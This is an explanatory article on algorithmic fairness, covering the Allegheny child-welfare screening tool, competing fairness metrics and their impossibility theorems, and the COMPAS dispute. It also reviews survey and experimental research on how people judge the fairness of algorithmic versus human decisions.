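# Whose sense of fairness should shape algorithms? Public attitudes, stakeholder input and the limits of turning fairness into numbers

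## What makes an automated decision fair, and where do human choices enter?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on computer predictions are fair to the people they affect, and how to check. Lenders use such predictions to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort applicants, courts to decide who waits for trial in jail, and public agencies to choose which households to visit. The predictions usually come from a statistical model fitted to past cases. The model estimates something not yet known about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan or appear in court, and a rule or an official turns the estimate into a decision. Researchers call the person affected the decision subject.

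The debate over what makes a decision fair predates the use of software to make it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair school or job test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The debate intensified again in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, and has continued since.

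Before an automated decision system can run or be called fair, people have to choose at least eight things: the outcome to predict, the data to learn from, the inputs, the weight each input carries, the cut-off at which a score triggers action, the groups to compare, the fairness metric, and the largest gap between groups they will tolerate. A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a model treats groups or individuals and returns a number. A child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania illustrates these choices well because both its owner and its critics have written about it at length.

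### One system from start to finish

Allegheny County, the area around Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, its call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a team led from Auckland University of Technology developed for the county. When a caller alleges neglect, the screener considers the tool's risk score along with other information and decides whether to open an investigation. The tool plays no part in screening allegations of abuse or severe neglect, because state law already requires an investigation in those cases.

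Some choices come before any modelling. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that fairness metrics take the system's goal and the possible actions as given. A court that can only release, set bail or detain has fewer options than one that can also text people reminders of their court dates or pay for their childcare. A metric can show that the court spreads detention evenly across groups without showing whether it should have detained anyone at all.

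Developers also choose which outcome to predict. The county wants to know whether a child is in danger, but no database records danger directly, so the developers picked a stand-in. Replacing an abstract idea with something a computer can measure is called operationalisation. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) gives the predicted event as a later foster care placement, while the county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Placement is an action the agency takes, so it is not the same as harm. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, describes the feedback loop this creates, in which the score influences the agency's actions and those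 actions are later used to judge whether the score was right. Tools for the courts have a similar weakness because they count arrests as crimes, so a group that police arrest more readily looks more criminal in the data.

The version that the ACLU studied used data from hotline referrals between 2010 and 2014. Each record held roughly 800 variables, including earlier referrals, jail and juvenile-probation records, behavioural-health information and birth records. The ACLU objects that jails and health agencies have long treated communities unequally, and that a model built on their records reflects this. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two problems that people tend to lump together as "biased data". The first is that records can misrepresent the world. For example, courts can't observe whether defendants they kept in jail would have offended if released, so training samples usually leave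 those defendants out. The second is that records can accurately describe an unjust world, which may have no technical remedy.

The developers used a numerical threshold to choose which of the 800 variables to keep as inputs. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they called the threshold "rather arbitrary" and attributed it to "trial and error". According to the ACLU, it could have determined whether a parent's mental-health diagnosis, or a family's past eligibility for benefits, affected the chance of an investigation. Other designers have chosen inputs on openly moral grounds. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and one pretrial tool now disregards old missed court dates. These rules rest on the view that old information should stop counting against a person, even if it still has predictive value.

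Software normally fits the weights, though people adjust them afterwards. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool, scores nine factors to estimate the chances of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*. Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the people behind the tool, is quoted in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) as saying that its points began as odds ratios, which measure how strongly a factor goes with an outcome, and that the developers rounded them to make scoring easier. What a given score leads to depends on a table of release conditions that each locality draws up.

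Allegheny's model produces a probability for each child, which the county converts to a score from 1 to 20, where 20 means the top five percent of the test data. Fewer than half the children with the top score are later removed from home. The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the referral, or a label that depends on it. The ACLU gives the example of a call about a five-year-old in a family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. Because one child scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, the whole family falls under the "high-risk protocol", and an investigation follows unless a supervisor overrides it. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the county recommends no investigation. In all other cases the screener decides. The ACLU calculated that the household rule labels 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households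 high risk.

Those two percentages depend on which groups the auditors chose to compare. They compared Black with non-Black households to match how the developers had reported their own results. A split by income, or by race and sex together, might have shown a different gap. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women. The women could not prove sex discrimination because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination because Black men had not.

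People also have to choose a fairness metric and decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) report in *I think this is fair* that experts have proposed 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used, and that practitioners tend to choose popular ones that are easy to compute. The paper also describes two common rules for the tolerated gap. One requires the less favoured group to get the good outcome at no less than 80% of the other group's rate, and the other allows a difference of up to ten percent. Allegheny's households can illustrate both rules, if the second is read as ten percentage points. The shares of households not labelled high-risk are 67% in one group and 80% in the other. Their ratio is 84%, which passes the first rule, but their difference is 13 points, which fails the second. Comparing the shares that are labelled high-risk,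 33% and 20%, gives a ratio of 61%, which fails the first rule as well.

### The main metrics, worked on two groups

In a hypothetical example, a model flags people for fraud inspection in two groups of 100. Fraud has been committed by 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. These shares, 50% and 20%, are called base rates. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the people who committed fraud and wrongly flags 20% of everybody else. Each person then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether they committed fraud and whether the model flagged them.

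| | True case | Not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives (TP): 40 in A, 16 in B | False positives (FP): 10 in A, 16 in B |
| Not flagged | False negatives (FN): 10 in A, 4 in B | True negatives (TN): 40 in A, 64 in B |

The common group metrics are fractions of these counts, and each requires its fraction to be the same in both groups.

| Metric | Fraction that must match | Group A | Group B |
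|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged: (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 32% |
| Equal error rates (both rows must match) | False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| | False negative rate: FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of non-cases left alone: TN / (TN + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% |

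Equal opportunity means that people who truly qualify for the favourable decision have the same chance of getting it in each group. Here the favourable decision is to be left alone, and the people who qualify are the non-cases. For a loan, where the positive decision is the favourable one, that chance would be TP / (TP + FN). Equal error rates are also called "equalized odds".

So the model meets the standards of equal error rates and equal opportunity, but a member of group B still has grounds for complaint. Half the flags in her group are mistakes, compared with one in five in group A, and inspectors visit 16 innocent people in her group but only 10 in the other. Members of group A could complain that inspectors visit them more often, 50 times to 32. Both complaints arise even though the counts are correct and nobody has tampered with the model.

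Mitchell and colleagues link fairness metrics to different points of view. Error rates suit the person being judged, because an innocent person wants to know how often innocent people like her get flagged. Predictive parity suits the official, who wants to know how far to trust a flag. Demographic parity ignores what people actually did, which seems a defect only if the record of what they did is reliable. If arrests are a distorted measure of crime, for example, error rates computed from arrests are distorted too.

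Two further ideas do not come directly from the table. Calibration extends predictive parity to scores, so that in each group about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be true cases. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would stay the same if a person's protected trait, such as race or sex, were different. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits the idea to Kusner and colleagues, who based it on the theory of causal inference. To test it, someone must first decide what else about the person would have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* relays an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann in which a hiring model has no data on sex but favours mathematics graduates. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it means socially to be male, it is unclear what it would mean to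 change an applicant's sex while holding everything else fixed.

### Why the metrics collide

One might hope that a better model would pass every test in the table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it generally cannot. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The four boxes tie these numbers together:

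FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, matching the table. If engineers raise the share of correct flags in group B to 80%, the same as in A, while still catching 16 of the 20 true cases, the false positive rate in B must fall to 5%. The rate in A is still 20%, so innocent people in A are now more likely to be flagged than those in B. In general, if base rates differ and predictive parity holds, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both match across groups, as long as the model gets some flags right and some wrong. Demographic parity would also create errors, because the model would have to flag 50 people in group B, at least 30 of whom are not true cases.

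Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

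When a score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose true cases average x and non-cases average y in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of px + (1 − p)y, which must equal p. If the two groups have different base rates, subtracting one group's equation from the other's and dividing by the difference in base rates gives x − y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every true case must score 1 and every non-case 0, so prediction must be perfect.

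Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies whether a computer or a panel of judges assigns the risk scores.

Matsui Smola and Smola go further. They prove that if the data of two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. The proof establishes only that this further criterion exists, not that it matters. Their other finding is more useful in practice: partial fairness is attainable, but it reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows with the gap in base rates.

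Base rates are also less fixed than the theorems imply. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study people who change their behaviour in response to how an algorithm will classify them. They find an "escape route" from the conflict when behaviour can respond to incentives, though they state explicitly that the impossibility results still hold. Taking that route requires arguing about costs, benefits and incentives in a particular setting, which purely statistical metrics leave out.

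### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, which Northpointe (now equivant) sells to courts, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It does not use race as an input. The newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

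Northpointe answered that a flag meant much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own counts support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Northpointe was defending predictive parity, while ProPublica had tested error rates. Overall, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in these data had reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, no imperfect score could have met both standards.

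Chouldechova's equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap the base rates account for. If white defendants had the same share of flags that were correct and the same rate of missed reoffenders as Black defendants, their false positive rate would be about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the disparity that ProPublica found would therefore have remained.

The two sides also argued over method. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as flags. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity grew to three to one when only high scores were counted, and Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at a higher cut-off. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important mistake in the files that ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years. The exact base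 rates should therefore be treated with some caution, but the metrics conflict as long as the rates differ between groups, whatever their exact values.

The theorems rule out satisfying every fairness criterion at once, but they do not rank the criteria, and neither do general moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "treat like cases alike" supports both sides, because the like cases could be people who will behave alike or people with the same score. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration is necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different groups. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman focuses on the balance between false positives and false negatives, and treats a difference between groups in that balance only as a sign of possible unfairness that someone should investigate.

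Fairness also depends on how a score is used. If a high COMPAS score led to drug treatment or help finding work, an excess of false positives among Black defendants would seem much less harmful to them. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues more generally that unfairness comes from the rule for acting on a prediction, not from the prediction itself. That seems slightly too strong, because the choice of outcome and data can greatly bias a prediction before anyone acts on it. But it does explain why two people can agree on every number in the COMPAS tables and still disagree about whether the tool is fair.

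A decision can also be unfair in ways that comparisons between groups don't reveal. A court that jailed defendants on the toss of a coin would have equal error rates and demographic parity across groups, but every defendant could complain that the court had ignored the facts of their case.

### Perceived, formal and justified fairness

Suppose a city council adopts the model from the two-group example and publishes its equal error rates. The council has shown that the model is formally fair, meaning that it satisfies a stated metric within a stated tolerance. Anyone with the data can check this by arithmetic, but three questions remain open.

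Perceived fairness is a person's judgment that a decision, or the way it was made, is fair. Researchers can learn about it only by asking people or watching how they react. People may care about who gets what, which researchers call distributive fairness, or about how the decision was made, which they call procedural fairness. Luo and colleagues warn that a model can pass technical tests of fairness and still strike the public as unfair.

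Whether the decision is actually fair is a question of justified fairness, and answering it requires reasons. Chouldechova argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Neither counting errors nor counting opinions can settle the question. A large majority can approve of a rule that wrongs a minority, and people can reject a sound rule because nobody explained it to them. Their judgments may still be evidence of what is fair, particularly when they know things about the decision that its designers do not.

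The last question is who should have the authority to make these choices. The ACLU's auditors argue that design choices like the Auckland team's "rather arbitrary" threshold are policy decisions, and that the developers made them without meaningful democratic oversight. The county can point to community feedback and an independent ethical review during the tool's development, but these would not resolve the objection, even if the threshold was excellent, because the objection is about who had the right to set it. An elected council that understood statistics less well might have chosen a worse threshold but would still have had more right to choose.

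## What do people look at when they judge a decision fair, and does it matter that a machine makes it?

Psychologists began to study why people call a decision fair long before computers made many decisions. They study distributive fairness, procedural fairness and how the decision-maker treats the people affected. Researchers who study automated decisions have mostly borrowed these categories. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 of their studies and found that the quantitative ones relied mainly on a single question or on scales written for human decisions.

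### Who should get what

In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that people judge a share by comparing ratios. A worker asks whether her pay stands in the same proportion to her contribution as her colleague's pay does to his. This is the equity norm:

my outcome / my input = your outcome / your input

Two people can agree on equity, the norm that rewards should be proportional to contributions, and still disagree over what counts as a contribution. Suppose Ana and Ben earn $900 together, and Ana works 20 hours while Ben works 10. If contribution is measured in hours, equity gives Ana $600 and Ben $300, or $30 an hour each. But Ben might work twice as fast, and each might finish half the job. If contribution is measured by finished work, equity then gives them $450 each.

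In 1975, Morton Deutsch, another psychologist, added two norms to equity. Under equality, Ana and Ben get $450 each, whatever they contributed. Under need, whoever is worse off gets more, so if Ben has children to feed and Ana has savings, he might receive most of the money despite working less. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, note that people's choice of norm depends on their relationship, the goal of whoever is dividing things up, and what there is to divide. For example, the same person may split a restaurant bill equally but expect a sales bonus to depend on sales.

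People also disagree within a single setting. Starke and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Lee and Baykal in which participants divided rent, household chores, snacks or the credit for a game. Most called a division fair when it matched what they had put in, but some preferred equal shares, citing norms such as self-sacrifice. In two other studies, Lee and colleagues interviewed people affected by an algorithm that matches donated food to charities. Opinions on equality, equity and efficiency varied widely, even among people the decision affected in the same way. Koene and colleagues offered students five ways of allocating coursework topics, and the students could not agree on one.

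In two studies of lending, respondents had a clearer favourite. They rated it fairest to divide loan money in proportion to each applicant's repayment rate, rather than equally or by giving it all to the applicant most likely to repay. With $30,000 to lend and repayment rates of 80% and 40%, the first applicant would get $20,000 under the proportional split, $15,000 under the equal split and $30,000 under the third rule. Respondents may have been applying equity, with the repayment rate as the input, or they may have liked the compromise between the other two rules.

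### How the decision came about

In 1980, Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria for a fair procedure, which a claim for disability benefit can illustrate. Consistency means the agency applies the same test to every claimant. Bias suppression means the official has no grudge against the claimant and nothing to gain from a refusal. Accuracy requires correct medical facts in the file, and correctability requires a way to get mistakes reversed. Representativeness means the test reflects the concerns of the people it affects. Ethicality rules out methods such as deceiving the claimant to obtain evidence.

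John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied legal disputes in the 1970s and drew attention to how much control the parties have. A claimant may want some control over the result, or she may want voice, the chance to make her case before the official decides.

Procedure affects people's judgments of fairness even when the outcome disappoints them. *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, by Newman, Fast and Harmon, cites a study of performance reviews in which employees thought a less biased process was fairer even when it gave them lower ratings.

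Researchers also distinguish interpersonal fairness, which concerns whether officials treat people with dignity and respect, from informational fairness, which concerns whether they explain a decision candidly, thoroughly and in good time. A long-running study of layoffs that Wang and colleagues cite found that employees' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the organisation explained how and why it had made the cuts.

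These ideas do not all transfer easily to software. Starke and colleagues treat interpersonal fairness in an automated system as avoiding protected data and respecting privacy, which is quite different from being polite to someone. They also note that computer scientists often reduce procedural fairness to the choice of inputs, while social scientists include consistency and whether a decision can be reversed. Two studies of "procedural fairness" can therefore measure different things.

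The fairness metrics in the previous section mostly concern distribution. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal criteria are especially likely to miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest. For example, a council can publish equal error rates for its fraud model without telling residents whether an innocent person can find out why an inspector came, or object.

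### The pull of a favourable outcome

People tend to find a rule fairer when they do well under it. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who received a favourable decision, such as a judge approving their request, rated court officials as fairer. They also describe an experiment in which participants dividing resources between themselves and their group gave the group 75% when the decision was public and 30% when it was private. But people do not always act out of self-interest. Bargainers sometimes hesitate to take a gain that hurts someone else, and research on US presidential elections found that voters favour candidates who will treat demographic groups equally, regardless of the voters' own group.

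To compare the influence of self-interest with that of concern for other groups, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers value the site's "Master" qualification because it gives them access to exclusive tasks that often pay more. The researchers told workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm to award it. Each participant read how the organisation had built the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. In the biased version, the error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with similar gaps by age and race. In the unbiased version, every group's error rate was close to 6.4%. Participants had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before they could continue.

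Participants then submitted their worker ID and were told whether they had passed. The researchers had assigned passes and fails at random, as they explained to participants at the end. This let them separate the effect of the result from that of a worker's ability.

Across 579 responses, failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the biased table lowered it by 0.40. By these estimates, a worker who passed under the biased algorithm would rate it about 0.6 points fairer than a similar worker who failed under the unbiased one would rate theirs.

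The comparison depends partly on the size of the bias in the table, since a gap of 30 points between men and women might have moved the ratings much more than a gap of eight. Failing could also give participants a reason to doubt the algorithm. Of the 579 participants, 426 had expected to pass, so to many of them a fail looked like an error, and one of the six questions on the fairness scale was about whether the process would make mistakes. But people who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, which is harder to explain as a reasonable inference about accuracy.

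Approved borrowers will therefore probably rate a lender's model as fairer than rejected applicants will, so surveying only one group would skew the results. Asking people before they know their result would reduce this problem, although those who can guess it may still favour the rule that suits them.

### Human managers and algorithms compared

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) tested whether the same decision seems less fair when a machine makes it. Each of the 228 participants, all in the United States, read one of four workplace scenarios in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision. The tasks were assigning maintenance jobs in a factory, calling in a café worker at a few hours' notice, choosing applicants for interview from thousands of résumés, and rating call-centre staff by the content and tone of their calls. Lee classed the first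 two tasks as needing mechanical skills and the other two as needing human skills, and a small pilot survey supported the division.

Newman and colleagues focused on personnel decisions. They begin with a case at Google, where the "people analytics" department proposed using algorithms in hiring and promotion. The company's engineers rejected the idea even though management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate. The researchers ran five studies to find out why people affected by such decisions might object. In the first, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen the people. In the second, 1,654 employees of a large private university read about a possible new system for deciding their own raises, promotions and layoffs.

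The table gives average fairness ratings from both papers, all on seven-point scales. The last column shows Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. For Lee's two human tasks, *d* is estimated from her test statistics.

| Study | Decision | Human | Algorithm | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Assigning factory work | 6.21 | 5.90 | not significant |
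| Lee | Scheduling café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | not significant |
| Lee | Selecting job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | about 1.2 |
| Lee | Rating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | about 2.4 |
| Newman and colleagues, study 1 | Promotions and layoffs | 4.92 | 4.21 | 0.50 |
| Newman and colleagues, study 2 | University personnel decisions | 3.52 | 3.35 | 0.11 |
| Newman and colleagues, study 4 | Performance reviews | 4.35 | 3.87 | 0.39 |

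Lee had expected algorithms to seem fairer than managers in the human tasks, because people might think them less biased, but participants found them less fair. They mostly justified a manager's decision by the manager's authority and qualifications. When an algorithm assigned factory work, they praised its efficiency and lack of bias, but in hiring they doubted that it could recognise a good candidate. One wrote of the applicant, "He could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases."

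The café result shows that a bad decision can seem unfair whether a person or a machine makes it. Most participants objected to the short notice, and both versions scored below the midpoint of the scale. Lee found no difference in the factory case, but only about 28 people read each version of a scenario, so the study could have missed a modest preference for human managers.

Newman and colleagues attribute the preference to what they call reductionism. People believe that an algorithm turns a person into numbers, loses some of the information, and cannot put the rest in context. Participants in their first study thought that algorithms considered more factors than managers did (an average of 7.5 against 6) but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. Believing that a process considered these qualities was far more strongly associated with higher fairness ratings than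 believing that it considered hours worked or profitability.

The university study tested this by telling some employees that the system would emphasise numbers and others that it would emphasise qualities. The emphasis made a larger difference (*d* = 0.18) than whether a human team or an algorithm decided (*d* = 0.11), though both effects were small. Employees are likely to feel some of the same resentment towards human managers who judge them by numbers.

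Only the fifth study concerned hiring. Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they would record a video interview, and that a high score could lead to job opportunities. Overall, the students rated human and algorithmic evaluation about equally fair. A gap of half a standard deviation appeared only among students who received details of how the evaluator would assess their answers, facial expressions, posture and tone of voice. These details made the human evaluator seem fairer, but not the algorithm. The study suggests that knowing an algorithm has the relevant information may not persuade people that it can use it well, which is a narrower claim than that people dislike algorithmic hiring.

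Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023), in their *Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, combined 67 effect sizes from 21 studies of business and management, with a total sample of 7,818. On average, people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and more threatening than human ones, and found organisations that used them less attractive. The results varied between cultural regions, but not with a sample's average age or share of women. The overall average needs careful reading, because individual effects range from almost nothing in the university study to enormous in Lee's call centre. Its size depends on which tasks researchers chose, and it covers the workplace, where many decisions involve judging a person's character and potential.

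### Why the comparisons disagree

Outside the workplace the pattern is less clear. Starke and colleagues found 14 studies comparing the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions, and the results were mixed. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected an artificial intelligence to make the fairer decision and 33% expected a human to. In a study of university admissions, people rated the algorithm fairer in both its outcomes and its procedure. Studies of criminal justice and hiring more often found that people rated humans fairer, and other studies found no difference.

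The type of task explains some of this. A study by Nagtegaal compared simple and complex decisions. People thought humans were fairer in complex decisions, because they believed algorithms would not account for particular circumstances, and that algorithms were fairer in simple ones, because they saw humans as subjective. This fits Lee's results well. It also suggests that a label such as "hiring" is too broad to predict how people will react, since hiring includes both simple checks, such as whether an applicant holds a licence, and complex judgements, such as whether she would make a good manager.

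People can judge an algorithm fairer than a human even when the stakes are high. Araujo and colleagues found no overall difference in how fair respondents considered human and algorithmic decisions in media, health and justice. For high-impact decisions, however, respondents thought the algorithm fairer in health and justice. This may be because some serious decisions still look mechanical, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, and because a biased or tired human can do more damage when the stakes are high.

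People's judgments also depend heavily on which human they imagine deciding instead. Lee's scenarios featured a manager, whom participants assumed to be competent and entitled to decide. Miller and Keiser asked about automated and human policing. Black respondents in the United States rated automation as fairer, but only when they felt that their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers. Replacing a trusted supervisor with an algorithm is a different proposal from replacing a distrusted police force with one, even if the software is the same. Lee's and Newman's studies do not show how participants would have rated a manager they knew to be careless or prejudiced.

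People also apply several standards at once. Kaibel and colleagues found that respondents in Germany and the United States rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness. In Leventhal's terms, people commonly think a machine is consistent and suppresses bias, but doubt that it judges individuals accurately. Respondents will tend to favour the algorithm when a study's questions emphasise equal treatment and the human when they emphasise personal circumstances.

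That doubt about individual circumstances depends on what people believe machines can do, which can change. Lee's participants answered in September 2016, when few people had used software that could discuss the content of a conversation. Someone who now uses a chatbot every day might think differently about whether a computer can assess a customer call. People may also object for a reason that better software would not remove. One of Lee's participants said the job applicant should not "be judged by science or mathematics" at all.

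### What explanations, human oversight and appeals add

If people object to the way a machine decides, changing the procedure around the decision might help. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested such safeguards with 267 participants. Each read about a fictional process for approving a home or holiday loan. The descriptions varied in whether they included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations raised perceived informational fairness, and the right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness. Participants who rated either kind of fairness higher also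 tended to give a higher overall rating. Human oversight, in which a person looks for the algorithm's mistakes and corrects them, had no detectable effect, and neither did the purpose of the loan.

The weak effect of human oversight seems surprising, because people often ask for it. Further analysis by Yurrita and colleagues suggests this is because involving a human may make the process seem less consistent and more open to bias, so it may seem fairer on one of Leventhal's criteria but less fair on another. Participants' comments also revealed conflicts between wanting a human involved and wanting a quick answer, and between wanting a standard, factual process and wanting the lender to consider personal circumstances.

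The kind of human involvement also matters, because "a human in the loop" can describe several arrangements and people evidently distinguish between them. In the third study by Newman and colleagues, 189 participants read about a company awarding annual bonuses. When the personnel team could adjust an algorithm's figures by up to 10%, participants saw this as about as unfair as leaving everything to the algorithm. When the team reached its own view and could then consult the algorithm, they saw this as comparable to a purely human decision. In a Mechanical Turk scenario, Wang and colleagues found that having staff consider the algorithm's decisions case by case made no significant difference. Nagtegaal, however, found that people thought a combination of human and algorithm fairest for complex decisions.

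Appeals have mixed results too. Vaccaro and colleagues tried several designs for an appeal, and none made people think the decision was fairer. Even in the loan study, where the right to contest raised procedural fairness overall, participants could still rate their voice and their influence over the outcome poorly. An appeal gives an applicant a chance to get a mistake corrected after the decision, but she may have wanted to explain a gap in her income before the lender refused her.

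An explanation can make a decision seem more or less fair, depending on what it reveals. Starke and colleagues report an experiment in which explaining how an algorithm divided resources raised its perceived fairness when the explanation helped people see that the division was equal, and lowered it when they saw that it was uneven. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, transparency had no significant effect on average, but it made people react more strongly against the biased algorithm. The form of an explanation can also matter. In a study by Binns and colleagues, participants who saw several kinds of explanation thought a decision less fair when the explanation presented similar past cases than when it described what change in the facts would have changed the result.

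A serious objection to using any of these ratings as a measure of success is that a company can raise them without making any decision fairer. In the loan study, the process was fictional, and the ratings rose because the descriptions changed. A real lender could likewise advertise a right to appeal but uphold every refusal, and new customers would have no way to know. Newman and colleagues suggest that managers might present algorithms as objectively fairer than people. This advice is useful only if the claim is true, because a false claim would be manipulation.

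Lindermayr and colleagues offer a psychological reason to take the objection seriously. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which people who lack the time, motivation or ability to examine something closely rely on superficial cues. Many people affected by a decision are in that position, and a line saying that a person has reviewed it could serve as such a cue. Lindermayr and colleagues therefore propose a framework that requires both formal checks of the system and judgments from the people subject to it, and that aims for those judgments to be well informed.

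Explanations and appeals still have value despite this objection. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded her income wrongly can appeal to get the figure corrected, and the next decision will be more accurate. The lender can check whether this happens by counting how many applicants appeal, how many refusals it reverses, and how many wrong refusals it leaves standing. Giving people reasons and a hearing can also make a procedure fairer in itself, even when the result stays the same, but someone with the power to change the result must actually hear the case. Rewarding designers for high ratings alone could discourage honesty, because an accurate explanation of an unequal system may lower its rating.

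### What national surveys can and cannot tell a designer

Most of the experiments above used online workers or students. National surveys reach a much broader public but ask less specific questions. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Sixty percent said they were uncomfortable with artificial intelligence (AI) in their own healthcare for things like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

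When Pew asked about eight uses of AI in healthcare, the answers varied by task, much as the experiments would suggest. For translation for a patient, 26% would accept AI on its own, a further 52% would accept it with a final human review, and 12% wanted no AI at all. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would accept AI on its own and 46% wanted it to play no part. About half or more would let AI help analyse and explain scans and test results if a human reviewed the work.

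People who were uncomfortable with AI did not necessarily expect poor results. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI would lead to better health (37%) or worse health (36%), and 26% expected little difference. About half thought it would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. Some people may therefore expect AI to improve health and still dislike how it would change their treatment, which measuring accuracy would not reveal.

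Two other Pew findings from 2026 concern information and control. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about using AI in their care. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports that 53% feel they have little or no control over how AI is used in their care. Both results fit the older research on informational fairness and voice. They don't show what kind of control people want, such as a right to refuse, a right to appeal, or a say in the hospital's rules.

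Attitudes also differ between countries, and between the public and specialists. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the research institute's annual AI Index, includes 2025 survey data showing widespread optimism about AI in Indonesia and China and some of the lowest agreement with positive statements about it in Japan. In the same chapter, 44% of the US public and 84% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. Neither comparison measures whether people consider a particular decision fair. Someone can expect AI to improve medicine and still think that an insurer's algorithm treats claimants badly.

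An insurer that wanted to design its claims system around public opinion would get limited guidance from the Pew survey. The survey shows that many people oppose AI in claims decisions, but they might be worried about errors, privacy, the lack of a sympathetic listener, or the insurer's motives. Each worry calls for a different response. The phrase "human review" could mean an employee who studies the whole file or one who approves a hundred recommendations an hour. Respondents also had no information about the existing human process, which may wrongly refuse more claims than a model would.

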